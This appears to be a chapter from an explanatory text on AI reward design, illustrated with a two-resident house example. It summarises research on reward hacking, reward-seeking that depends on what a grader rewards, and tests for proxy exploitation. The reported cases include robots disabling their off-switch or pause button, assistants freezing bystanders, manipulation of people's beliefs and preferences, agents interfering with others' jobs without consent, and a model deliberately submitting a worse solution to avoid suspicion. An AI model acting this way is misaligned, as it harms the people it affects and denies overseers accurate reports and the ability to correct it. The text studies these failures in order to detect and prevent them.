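Yang and colleagues studied what happens to a bystander whom the reward leaves out. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over time, discounting later steps, and call the expected total J. They then compare the trained assistant's policy π with that of a reference assistant:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{ref}) - J_B(\pi)$$

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is above zero. Counting the places the bystander can reach would miss some of the harm, just as it overrates the broken lift.

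Their theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ, compared with the reference assistant. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, again discounting later steps. Let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does differently. Then

$$\eta\,\delta > \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; D_B > 0$$

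Suppose Ben loses 2 bits with each BLOCK and η is 5, so he loses at least 10 bits. If the helper's other actions give him back at most 4, he ends up at least 6 bits worse off. The proof is essentially this subtraction. Only an experiment can show how often a trained assistant will choose BLOCK.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 random five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and bystander each headed for a goal and received a new one on arrival. The assistant had one of four sets of abilities, with 100 grids for each. It was rewarded either for the user's empowerment over three steps or for progress towards the user's inferred goal. The reference assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

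| What the assistant could do | Reward: user's empowerment | Reward: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two rewards differed significantly only in the last two rows. Even a tiny loss counts under the definition, so an assistant with small, random effects on the bystander would also cause a loss in about half the grids. The rates near 50 per cent are therefore weak evidence of harm, but the 96 per cent rate is strong evidence.

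The power to freeze the bystander made the goal-inferring assistant much worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise interfering with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do so, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Its rate went from 31 to 27 per cent, which is within the margin of error. This protection comes from a crude model of the bystander, and an assistant with a better model might have more reason to freeze the bystander.

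In the grids with the most harm, the assistants hindered the bystander in several other ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and waited in it. A third left the bystander boxed into a corner because the user never needed to go there. The third case counts as disempowerment only because the random reference assistant would sometimes have moved the box.

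One remedy is joint empowerment, which adds the bystander's empowerment to the reward. Yang and colleagues tested it with equal weights on 110 further grids, in which each person had to fetch a key before reaching the goal. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 grids and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned significantly more reward and the user significantly less. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander is able to do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

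### Adding rooms or adding bits

Joint empowerment adds bits. A designer could just as easily add rooms, and in Ana's house the helper would then act differently.

| Action | Rooms, Ana + Ben | Bits, Ana + Ben |
|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| HOLD | 8 + 4 = 12 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| BLOCK | 16 + 1 = 17 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

A helper that gives Ana and Ben equal weight can still choose differently depending on whether it adds up their rooms or their bits. If it adds rooms, it blocks Ben's door, because choosing BLOCK over HOLD gives Ana eight more rooms (16 instead of 8) and Ben three fewer (1 instead of 4). If it adds bits, it holds Ana's door, because every doubling counts as one bit, so BLOCK would gain Ana one bit and lose Ben two.

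Nothing about the house shows which scale is right. The choice is a moral one, because using bits makes each room count for more when a person has few, even if a designer chooses bits only because information theory uses them. Bits also don't always protect Ben. If BLOCK gave Ana 64 rooms, its total would be 6 and the helper would shut him in.

### An objective that favours the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham list conditions that a fair total should meet and work out which formulas satisfy them. They start from their measure of individual power, I, which counts the goals a person could achieve and uses the exponent ζ to favour reliable ones. The robot never tries to learn which goal a person actually has. Every possible state of the world must belong to at least one goal, all goals count equally, and a goal out of reach adds nothing. With ζ = 2, the broken lift gives Ana −3 bits.

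Four conditions largely determine how to combine people's power:

| Condition | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|
| Everyone counts alike, and people whose power stays the same don't affect a comparison | The total depends on a sum with one term per person |
| Making every goal harder to achieve by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of situations | Each term is linear or exponential in power |
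| Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing | Each term approaches zero as power grows |
| Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one improves the total | Only a negative exponential remains |

The result, measured in bits, is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where ξ sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. Take ξ = 1 and treat each room as a goal that a resident can reach for certain. WAIT gives a sum of 1/4 + 1/4, so P is 1. HOLD gives 1/8 + 1/4, so P is 1.42. BLOCK gives 1/16 + 1, so P is −0.09, and the helper holds the door. However many rooms Ana gained from BLOCK, P would stay below zero, because Ben's term alone is 1.

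*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives an idea of how much one person must gain to justify another's loss. If Ana and Ben have 100 options each, taking one from Ben is justified only if Ana gains at least two. If Ana already has 200, she must gain at least five. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who already has a choice can justify reducing someone from two options to one, but gains to several people can. For example, if three residents have two rooms each, the robot may confine one of them to a single room to give each of the others more than four. To rule this out when 100 others stand to gain, ξ would have to be about 6.7.

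The robot must also weigh the present against the future and allow for chance. Heitzig and Potham combine the values of P over time into a long-term score:

$$L = -\log_2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P_u}\Big)^{\rho}\right]$$

Here η, which earlier stood for the number of trade-off actions, sets how strongly the robot avoids periods when people have little power, and ρ sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty. The conditions would also allow formulas that are indifferent to risk or to inequality over time, or even favour them. Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious ones, so part of the objective still depends on their judgement.

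This caution reduces the helper's incentive to gather power before it helps, but doesn't eliminate it. With γ = 0.9, a helper that simply added Ana's bits over time would keep her waiting for up to 6 steps while it took over the locks, compared with at most 3 steps when ξ, η and ρ all equal 1. With γ = 0.99, the limit falls from 68 steps to 40.

### What a robot with this objective would do

Heitzig and Potham analysed several simple situations. A robot that maximised plain empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible, but their robot would stop before the person became confused. For someone who favours better options with strength β, the best menu has about (eᵝ − 1)/(ζ − 1) items. With ζ = 2, that is about 6 items for β = 2 and 19 for β = 3.

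The robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before acting. If Ana pressed the wrong button 10 per cent of the time and discounted each step of delay by 1 per cent, it would ask her once. This would raise her discounted chance of getting what she wanted from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time would lower it slightly. The robot would also commit in advance to how it responds to each command, because people plan better when they know this. It would usually divide resources equally between two people, unless power rose very steeply with resources.

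Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The robot would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because people would lose its help for good. It might also disable the pause button if a person were likely to press it often, leaving them unable to stop the robot when they had reason to. In one simulation, where the robot's help raised a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, it left the pause button working only if the person's chance of pressing it at each step was below about 1 in 11.

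The robot might also deceive people about one another. Ana and Ben, for example, might each do the housework only if they believed the other always did. The robot could then gain by encouraging that belief in both of them. This is manipulation, even though both might end up with more power. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot expects.

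The 2025 version includes one small experiment. A simulated person stood behind a locked door, and in all five training runs the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The experiment had only one person, so it couldn't test how the objective balances people against each other.

### Comparing and modelling people

The objective gives priority to whoever has least power, so it has to compare Ana's power with Ben's. Power is easier to compare than happiness in one respect, because each goal's probability lies between 0 and 1 and nobody can dominate the total by wanting one thing enormously. But the comparison depends on how finely the designer divides up the goals. Suppose the model counts 16 places to sit in each of Ben's rooms as separate goals, but still counts each of Ana's rooms as one goal. Ben then appears to have 6 bits of power under WAIT or HOLD and 4 under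 BLOCK. With ξ = 1, HOLD scores 2.83 and BLOCK scores 3, so the helper shuts him in. Adding bits would still favour HOLD, because the finer description adds 4 bits to Ben's score for every action.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest treating every state of the world as a goal. The designer would then no longer need a separate list of goals, but the result would depend on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states.

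They also accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme. With ξ = 1, if Ben had no choice at all, giving him a tenth of a bit of power would count for more than raising Ana from 4 bits to unlimited power. Some people would call that fair, but others would object that a helper could spend all its time on tiny improvements for one person.

The robot's model of people must also cover their habits, their mistakes and what they expect of others. The robot earns a high score whenever this model shows people as powerful, whether or not they are. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models. If the robot wrongly modelled Ana as knowing what every button on her unlabelled keypad did, it would have no reason to label the buttons. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

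### When people compete for help

A helper that learns what several people want gives each of them a reason to exaggerate. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, 2020) extended assistance games to a robot that serves many people and maximises the sum of their payoffs. They point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such a robot. One of these, by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, covers any procedure that chooses between three or more outcomes without using chance. Such a procedure either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes gives people a reason to act strategically. Rewards based on feelings have a similar weakness, because people can exaggerate their distress.

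In a second paper of the same name, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found a partial solution to this problem. People first work for themselves while the robot watches, and then the robot helps. Suppose Ben wants the robot to spend the afternoon on the garden instead of on Ana's errands. He could garden all morning to seem keener than he is, but he would lose 3 units of reward by doing so. He would gain overall if the robot's afternoon of gardening were worth 5 units to him, but not if it were worth 2. People reveal their preferences honestly when they earn enough of their reward through their own work, so the method suits a robot that does only a modest share of the work.

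Ana and Ben could instead each have a helper, so the designer would not have to weigh them against each other in one reward. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent serving everyone. In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams with one agent per researcher achieved 30 and 12 per cent, even though the agents could message each other. As teams grew, fewer of the agents did anything.

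Separate agents can do better with the right instructions. In a simulated clinic where each patient had an agent, a team of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, the team succeeded in 95.3 per cent.

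Separate agents don't remove the need to compare people either. Paliskara and colleagues had to assign a value to each researcher's jobs to score the computing test. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a reward based on the group's total could encourage interference.

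### Which beings count

All these formulas start from a list of whose interests to include. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways an agent with human-like sympathy could get the list wrong. It might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria. Or it might care about things that don't feel, such as teddy bears, and spend resources on them that people need.

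Byrnes thinks people have inborn ways of recognising one another from faces, gait, speech sounds and soft touch. These reliably include family members and exclude bacteria, but people disagree about flies. The boundary can also move, as when someone starts to care about bees because their friends do. Sympathy can fail even at close range, and *Social drives 1* gives the example of an observer who notices a person's deformities instead of their face. A detector trained on typical faces might similarly overlook someone with a paralysed face.

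A reward based on options doesn't depend on faces, but a program can calculate it for anything that moves. Suppose the helper mistakes a robot vacuum cleaner, stuck in a cupboard, for a third resident. In Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1, the vacuum cleaner adds 1 to the sum the helper tries to reduce, while Ana and Ben together add 0.5. The helper would free the vacuum cleaner before holding Ana's door, because freeing it to reach four rooms would cut the sum from 1.5 to 0.75, while holding the door would cut it only to 1.375. The more a formula favours the powerless, the more harm it does to include something by mistake or to leave out a powerless person.

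Byrnes calls these errors "false" only relative to what the designers hoped for, so they can't settle where the boundary should be by building a better detector. His example of misplaced sympathy is Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tried to help Google's chatbot LaMDA. Anthropic is less certain about its own model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company entertains the possibility that Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. If the helper in Ana's house had feelings, its loss of 1 from holding her door would also belong in the sum.

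## Testing whether the reward is being exploited

After choosing a source of reward and deciding whose interests to include, a designer still has only a proxy. A rising reward during training shows that the helper is getting better at earning it, but Ana and Ben may be no better off. The designer has to test separately whether they are, and can use the theory of how proxies fail to decide where to look.

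### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J for the expected return of a policy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{proxy}(\pi') > J_{proxy}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{true}(\pi') < J_{true}(\pi)$$

Suppose policy π′ earns a higher proxy reward than policy π but a lower true reward. Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress during training but makes the agent's behaviour worse. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward, whatever path training takes.

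One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave details out if the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

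That leeway disappears when policies can involve chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. The house example shows why, even without Ben, if Ana's payoff is the true reward and the number of rooms she can reach is the proxy.

| Policy | Rooms Ana can reach | Payoff to Ana |
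|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 4 | 2 |
| HOLD | 8 | 6 |
| BLOCK | 16 | 9 |
| Toss a coin between WAIT and BLOCK | 10 on average | 5.5 on average |

The proxy ranks the three actions correctly, but it prefers the coin toss to HOLD, and Ana does better under HOLD. Counting in bits doesn't fix this. A helper that blocks Ben's door 55 per cent of the time and otherwise waits gives Ana an average of 3.1 bits, compared with 3 under HOLD, but her average payoff is 5.85 instead of 6. An expected return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy reaches them, so mixing policies changes both returns linearly. If the two rewards space the outcomes differently, some mixture will rank above another policy under one reward and below it under the other.

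The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that act with very little randomness. It does not apply to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that for any such list there is a safe proxy that is not trivial and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. But most learning algorithms adjust probabilities continuously, so they don't work from a finite list.

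The theorem shows only that a bad pair of policies exists. Training may never find it, and the loss may be small, as it is with the coin toss. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict for this reason. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them only to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and having people validate that policy before anyone relies on it.

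### Why selection favours errors

The harm from a hackable proxy depends on how hard the agent optimises it. In a simple model, each candidate policy's proxy score is its true value plus an error. The value and the error are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training picks the candidate with the highest proxy score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.55. Since true value and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that score on average, so the winner's true value is about 1.77. Selecting directly on true value would have given 2.51.

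| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

More selection still helps here, although the proxy overstates the gain by a growing amount. Selecting with a noisier proxy helps less. If the error's standard deviation is 3, the best of 100 scores 7.93 on the proxy but has a true value of 0.79.

The outcome is much worse if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. With normally distributed errors, a very high score usually requires both a high true value and a large error, because an extreme amount of either is very unlikely. Suppose instead that the chance of the error exceeding t is 1/t² for any t above 1. The largest error is then typically around 10 among 100 candidates, 100 among 10,000, and 1,000 among a million, while the largest true values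 in those groups are only about 2.5, 3.9 and 4.9. Selecting the highest score from a few candidates still favours high true values, so the winner's expected true value rises at first as candidates are added. It then falls back towards 0, the average for a candidate picked at random, because with enough candidates the winner is the one with the largest error.

Errors of this kind may well occur when the helper can cover a sensor or sway a judge with one odd phrase. Real training also differs from random draws because once an agent finds an error that raises its reward, it will look for more like it.

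### Failures that appear as agents improve

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested this on trained agents in 2022, using nine proxies with the three kinds of error described earlier. The agents controlled traffic, set restrictions in a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated patient or played an Atari game. The main experiments varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

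In one traffic test, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a busy motorway. The true reward was short journeys, and the proxy was high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. More capable agents, with larger networks, stopped the car on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway then moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped car never arrived. This is the same exploit as BLOCK in another setting.

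In four of the five cases where the true reward dropped, it dropped suddenly at some network size, as the agent switched to a different strategy. The drop was hard to predict from the results of smaller agents. Longer training, finer control and better observations could each lower the true reward too. The fifth case, the insulin test, is more debatable, because it is a failure only for a patient who cares most about cost. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more than it saved.

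Agents hacked proxies that had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, although the most highly correlated proxies were safe. Across the three actions in Ana's house, room count and payoff have a correlation of 0.96, yet room count still ranks the coin toss highest.

The paper also tested three detectors meant to identify problematic policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Given one acceptable and one problematic policy, the detectors picked out the problematic one between 45 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so these figures are rough.

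### Agents that aim at the reward itself

None of these agents needed to know that a reward existed. Language models, however, have learned a good deal about how developers train them, and can infer what a grader (the process that scores their output) is likely to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

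Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. One game-playing agent steered its boat in circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race, so it hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A coding model that considers faking its test results but refrains because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves exactly as its developers intended, but its reason for doing so no longer applies when nobody is checking.

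Ordinary tests can't tell a reward-seeking model from a well-intentioned one, because both do what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders preferred finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They used documents rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise the test.

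The models were saved copies from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also followed the grader's supposed programming style preferences more as training went on. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and developers, the models' behaviour changed much less. So the models had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just to documents.

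Training that teaches a model to cheat strengthens its tendency to seek reward. The average shift towards the grader was 86 points in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack its reward, compared with 33 in the original. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on coding tasks that they could cheat on. Both models also cheated on unfamiliar kinds of task and sought reward more than before.

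Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the July experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. The variety of the training may explain the difference. A habit that earns reward in only one house is reinforced only there, whereas working out what the reward responds to is reinforced in every house. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate even when it starts out very rare. This would be a problem for a designer who trains a helper in many different homes to make it adaptable, but so far this is a hypothesis.

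*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) aims to make such arguments quantitative. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. If it works as intended, a designer could trace reward-seeking to the part of training that encourages it and change that part, instead of penalising each bad act after it appears.

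### Changing the person instead of serving them

A helper can also increase its reward by influencing Ana herself. For example, it could manipulate her feelings by locking her in with amusing clips. A helper that infers her preferences could, less noticeably, change them to ones that are easier to satisfy.

Call this action PERSUADE. The helper tells Ana that the rooms beyond her door are cold and dull until she no longer wants to go there. By her new standards she is now as well off as if the door were open, with a payoff of 6 a day. By her original standards her payoff is still 2. If the reward is her current payoff minus the helper's costs, and persuading her has a one-off cost of c, the two plans are worth

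$$\text{HOLD every day: } \frac{6-1}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{PERSUADE once: } \frac{6}{1-\gamma} - c$$

Persuasion has the higher return whenever c is below 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99, if holding the door reduces the reward by 1 each time. The helper may need to persuade a person only once but would have to keep serving them, so the further ahead it looks, the more persuasion it can justify. Training will reinforce discouraging remarks if they happen to be followed by higher rewards, even if the helper doesn't intend to persuade anyone.

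The designer could score the helper by what Ana wanted at the start. PERSUADE would then earn only 2 a day, less than HOLD. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. If the helper truthfully tells Ana that the kitchen floor has just been washed, she may decide to stay where she is, yet the helper would still earn reward for getting her to the kitchen, as she originally wanted.

Full empowerment avoids the problem, but effective empowerment does not, even though neither refers to what Ana wants. Effective empowerment depends on how she behaves. With eight rooms open, a helper could raise her score from 0.75 bits to 3 by talking her out of her preference for the study, without opening or closing any doors.

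### Whether manipulation has a usable definition

The obvious remedy is to forbid manipulation, but that requires a definition that separates it from good advice. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that a useful definition exists for manipulation, empowerment or corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. All three concepts depend on a person having fixed goals for the AI to serve, but people's goals are partly unsettled, and other people and machines can change them.

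Byrnes thinks our everyday notion of manipulation rests on an intuition about free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and regard Ahmed as his instrument. This requires Bob's will to have no causes, but everything a person wants has causes. The better an AI can predict someone, the less the intuition applies, because the AI will model that person's wishes as one more thing that responds to circumstances. People also tend to call influence they approve of "counsel" and influence they dislike "manipulation".

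He goes through the proposals he knows of and finds none that would solve his problem:

| Proposal | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| Penalise any change from what the person would want if the AI did nothing | Even a plain true fact can change what somebody wants |
| Allow only changes towards what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection | He has no idea which reward would produce that aim |
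| Let the AI learn to protect its own goals, then protect people's in the same way | An AI that wants only paperclips defends a fixed goal, whereas people are still working theirs out |
| Make the AI indifferent to what the person ends up wanting | It can't explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the person understands |
| Have the AI copy human judgements of good and bad influence | It could gradually shift those judgements |

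The first proposal is a stopgap from Max Harms, who admits that it would discourage harmless conversation about philosophy. Byrnes later added that he may have overstated his criticism of it.

In the most substantial reply, a commenter called John argued that a general intelligence solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could improve its results by taking over the parts working on others, the system would keep disrupting itself and would not be very intelligent. He concluded that any capable AI must contain some form of non-manipulation between its parts, and that there may be a natural form that people could discover and use. He conceded that his argument doesn't reveal what that form is.

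Byrnes answered with the example of someone drying a wool sweater to wear that evening. The person avoids ruining it in a hot dryer because they keep in mind that they want to look nice, without one separate module having to respect another. John replied that people often become absorbed in a subgoal and forget its purpose. Byrnes agreed, but said they notice afterwards and learn from it. Another commenter thought that any precise account of how minds stay coherent would be a solution, whether or not minds have separate modules.

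John's argument makes it more plausible that some such principle exists, but it doesn't apply well to Ana. Within one mind, the larger goal determines when a part has overstepped. For example, drying the sweater has gone wrong if the sweater no longer looks nice. But when Ana is deciding how she wants to live, there is no larger goal to check the helper's influence against.

Byrnes also considers that people manage to be helpful with the same confused concepts. He answers that people who become good at influencing others mostly use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership, and he expects an AI to do the same and call it helpful advice. This is a serious worry about systems that understand people far better than people understand themselves, but a rougher test is still informative for a household helper. The designer can record how people's wants change while they live with the helper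 and check whether the changes mostly reduce its work. Good advice will sometimes increase that work by making Ana harder to please. If 40 out of 50 changes of mind reduce the helper's work, compared with about half under a helper that gets no reward from them, the designer should find out what the helper has been telling people.

### A test procedure

The designer can combine these findings into five steps.

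1. Before training, set aside an independent measure of how people fare. In Ana's house, a visitor might interview both residents every month with the helper out of the room. The measure must play no part in the reward, and the designer shouldn't use it to choose between helpers either. If they train 20 helpers and keep the one with the best interview results, selection will favour errors in the interviews too, and they will need a second measure to check the winner.

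2. Increase optimisation and capability in small steps, and plot the reward and the independent measure together. Network size, training time, precision of control and quality of sensors all count. A cheap addition is to let the helper propose 1, 10, 100 and then 1,000 plans and simulate the one with the highest reward each time. The designer should also repeat the training, since a single run may be unrepresentative. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times on rewards it chose for its own answers. Every run started from the same model, and they ended up very different, including one that announced its answer was worth "a full Band 10/10".

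3. Vary the people and what they want. A helper that looks good with one resident may simply suit that resident's habits. The helper that kept its partner out of a corridor showed its fault only because there was an apple at the far end. Some of the simulated residents should want their doors shut, some should be unable to return a favour, and some should need nothing. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to look for hidden faults in other models. When they scored each investigation on its own, it learned to manufacture alarming findings. Comparing investigations in pairs worked better, and they had to include models with no planted fault to keep false alarms low.

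4. Check whether the helper can alter what its reward estimator sees. One way is to install a second camera or microphone that the helper can't reach, and compare the two readings. Another is to train a copy of the helper in an empty house. With nobody there to help, any reward it learns to earn comes from a fault in the estimator. Ordinary performance figures may reveal nothing. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models learned shortcuts such as editing an exposed score field or behaving safely only in test-like situations. In some cases their normal scores held steady or even improved meanwhile.

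5. Inspect behaviour where the reward and the independent measure disagree most. The designer should watch the episodes with a high reward and a poor outcome first, and work out which kind of error produced them. Poor rewards with good outcomes are worth a look as well, because they show what the proxy fails to credit.

What to look for in the fifth step depends on where the reward comes from.

| Source of reward | Sign that the helper is exploiting it |
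|---|---|
| Written formula | Something the formula leaves out gets steadily worse as the reward rises |
| Options or empowerment | More rooms are open to Ana, but she reaches the one she is heading for less often |
| Preference inference | Ana's inferred wants drift towards whatever costs the helper least |
| Signs of feelings | The smile meter rises, but Ana's account to the visitor doesn't improve |
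| Language-model judge | Rewording the helper's report changes the rating, although the same things happened |
| The model's own rating or majority vote | Scores approach the maximum on every question, including those it gets wrong |
| Total over several people | The total rises while one person's share falls |

### What the tests can miss

An agent that passes a test at one level of capability may still behave badly at the next. The traffic agents changed strategy suddenly, and a helper that keeps learning after testing could do the same in Ana's house.

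Detecting rare failures takes many test episodes. If a helper does something harmful in one episode out of 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 test episodes will contain no example. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 episodes, and more if the harm occurs only in circumstances the designer didn't think to simulate.

A helper that seeks reward and knows when somebody is checking could pass all five steps. Contrasting documents can reveal some of these models, but only if the documents change the models' beliefs, and the method requires access to the model's training. Models can recognise more direct tests more easily. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with the user because it identified a stated conflict between grader and user as a trap. They also cite an Anthropic report of a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then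 deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Comparing its score with a normal one would have shown nothing unusual.

Slow manipulation can corrupt the independent measure along with the reward. If the helper has persuaded Ana that the rest of the house isn't worth visiting, she will tell the visitor that she is content. Byrnes suggests judging an influence before it happens, since a brainwashed person will approve of it afterwards. Before the helper arrives, the visitor could ask Ana which kinds of persuasion she would accept, though she can't list them all.

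The tests also miss whatever the designer overlooked. If the designer left Ben out of both the reward and the interviews, a helper that shut him in his room every day could pass every step.

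## Limiting the damage when the reward is wrong

Some faults will survive every test, so a designer needs safeguards that work even when the fault is unknown. Suppose the helper's reward is Ana's choice, measured in bits, which is 2 under WAIT, 3 under HOLD and 4 under BLOCK. This reward wrongly ranks BLOCK first, but a good safeguard would still keep the helper from shutting Ben in.

### Choosing less greedily

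With soft maximisation, the helper picks higher-scoring actions more often but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. Each action's probability is proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, which is the Boltzmann rationality formula with the helper's reward R in place of Q. With β = 1, the helper waits 9 per cent of the time, holds Ana's door 24 per cent of the time and blocks Ben's 67 per cent of the time. A lower β makes the probabilities more even, but BLOCK stays the most likely and HOLD never rises above a third. Soft maximisation helps more when bad plans are rare. If one bad plan scored a point more than each of 100 good ones, the helper would pick it less than 3 per cent of the time with β = 1.

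*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced a different limit, the quantilizer, proposed by MIRI's Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, keeps the top-scoring fraction q, and picks from it at random. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. The pick is very likely safe, whereas an agent that optimises hard might end up choosing only among bad apples.

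A human carer might wait 50 per cent of the time, hold Ana's door 49.9 per cent of the time and block Ben's by mistake 0.1 per cent of the time. A helper that quantilizes the carer's behaviour with q = 0.1 holds Ana's door 99 per cent of the time and blocks Ben's 1 per cent of the time. This is far better than soft maximisation, but the risk accumulates over repeated choices. With one choice a day, the helper has a 97 per cent chance of shutting Ben in at least once in a year, compared with 31 per cent for the carer.

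Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weakening optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts good planning as much as bad. It also cites a narrower limit by Farquhar and colleagues, whose agents optimise only over the short term and rely on an overseer's approval for anything further ahead. This can prevent reward hacks that take several steps to set up, but it still requires a source of approval.

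### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer usually picks a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. It calls a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy does. In traffic with human drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so the correlation may not hold when a car does, and optimising for average speed leads the agent to do this.

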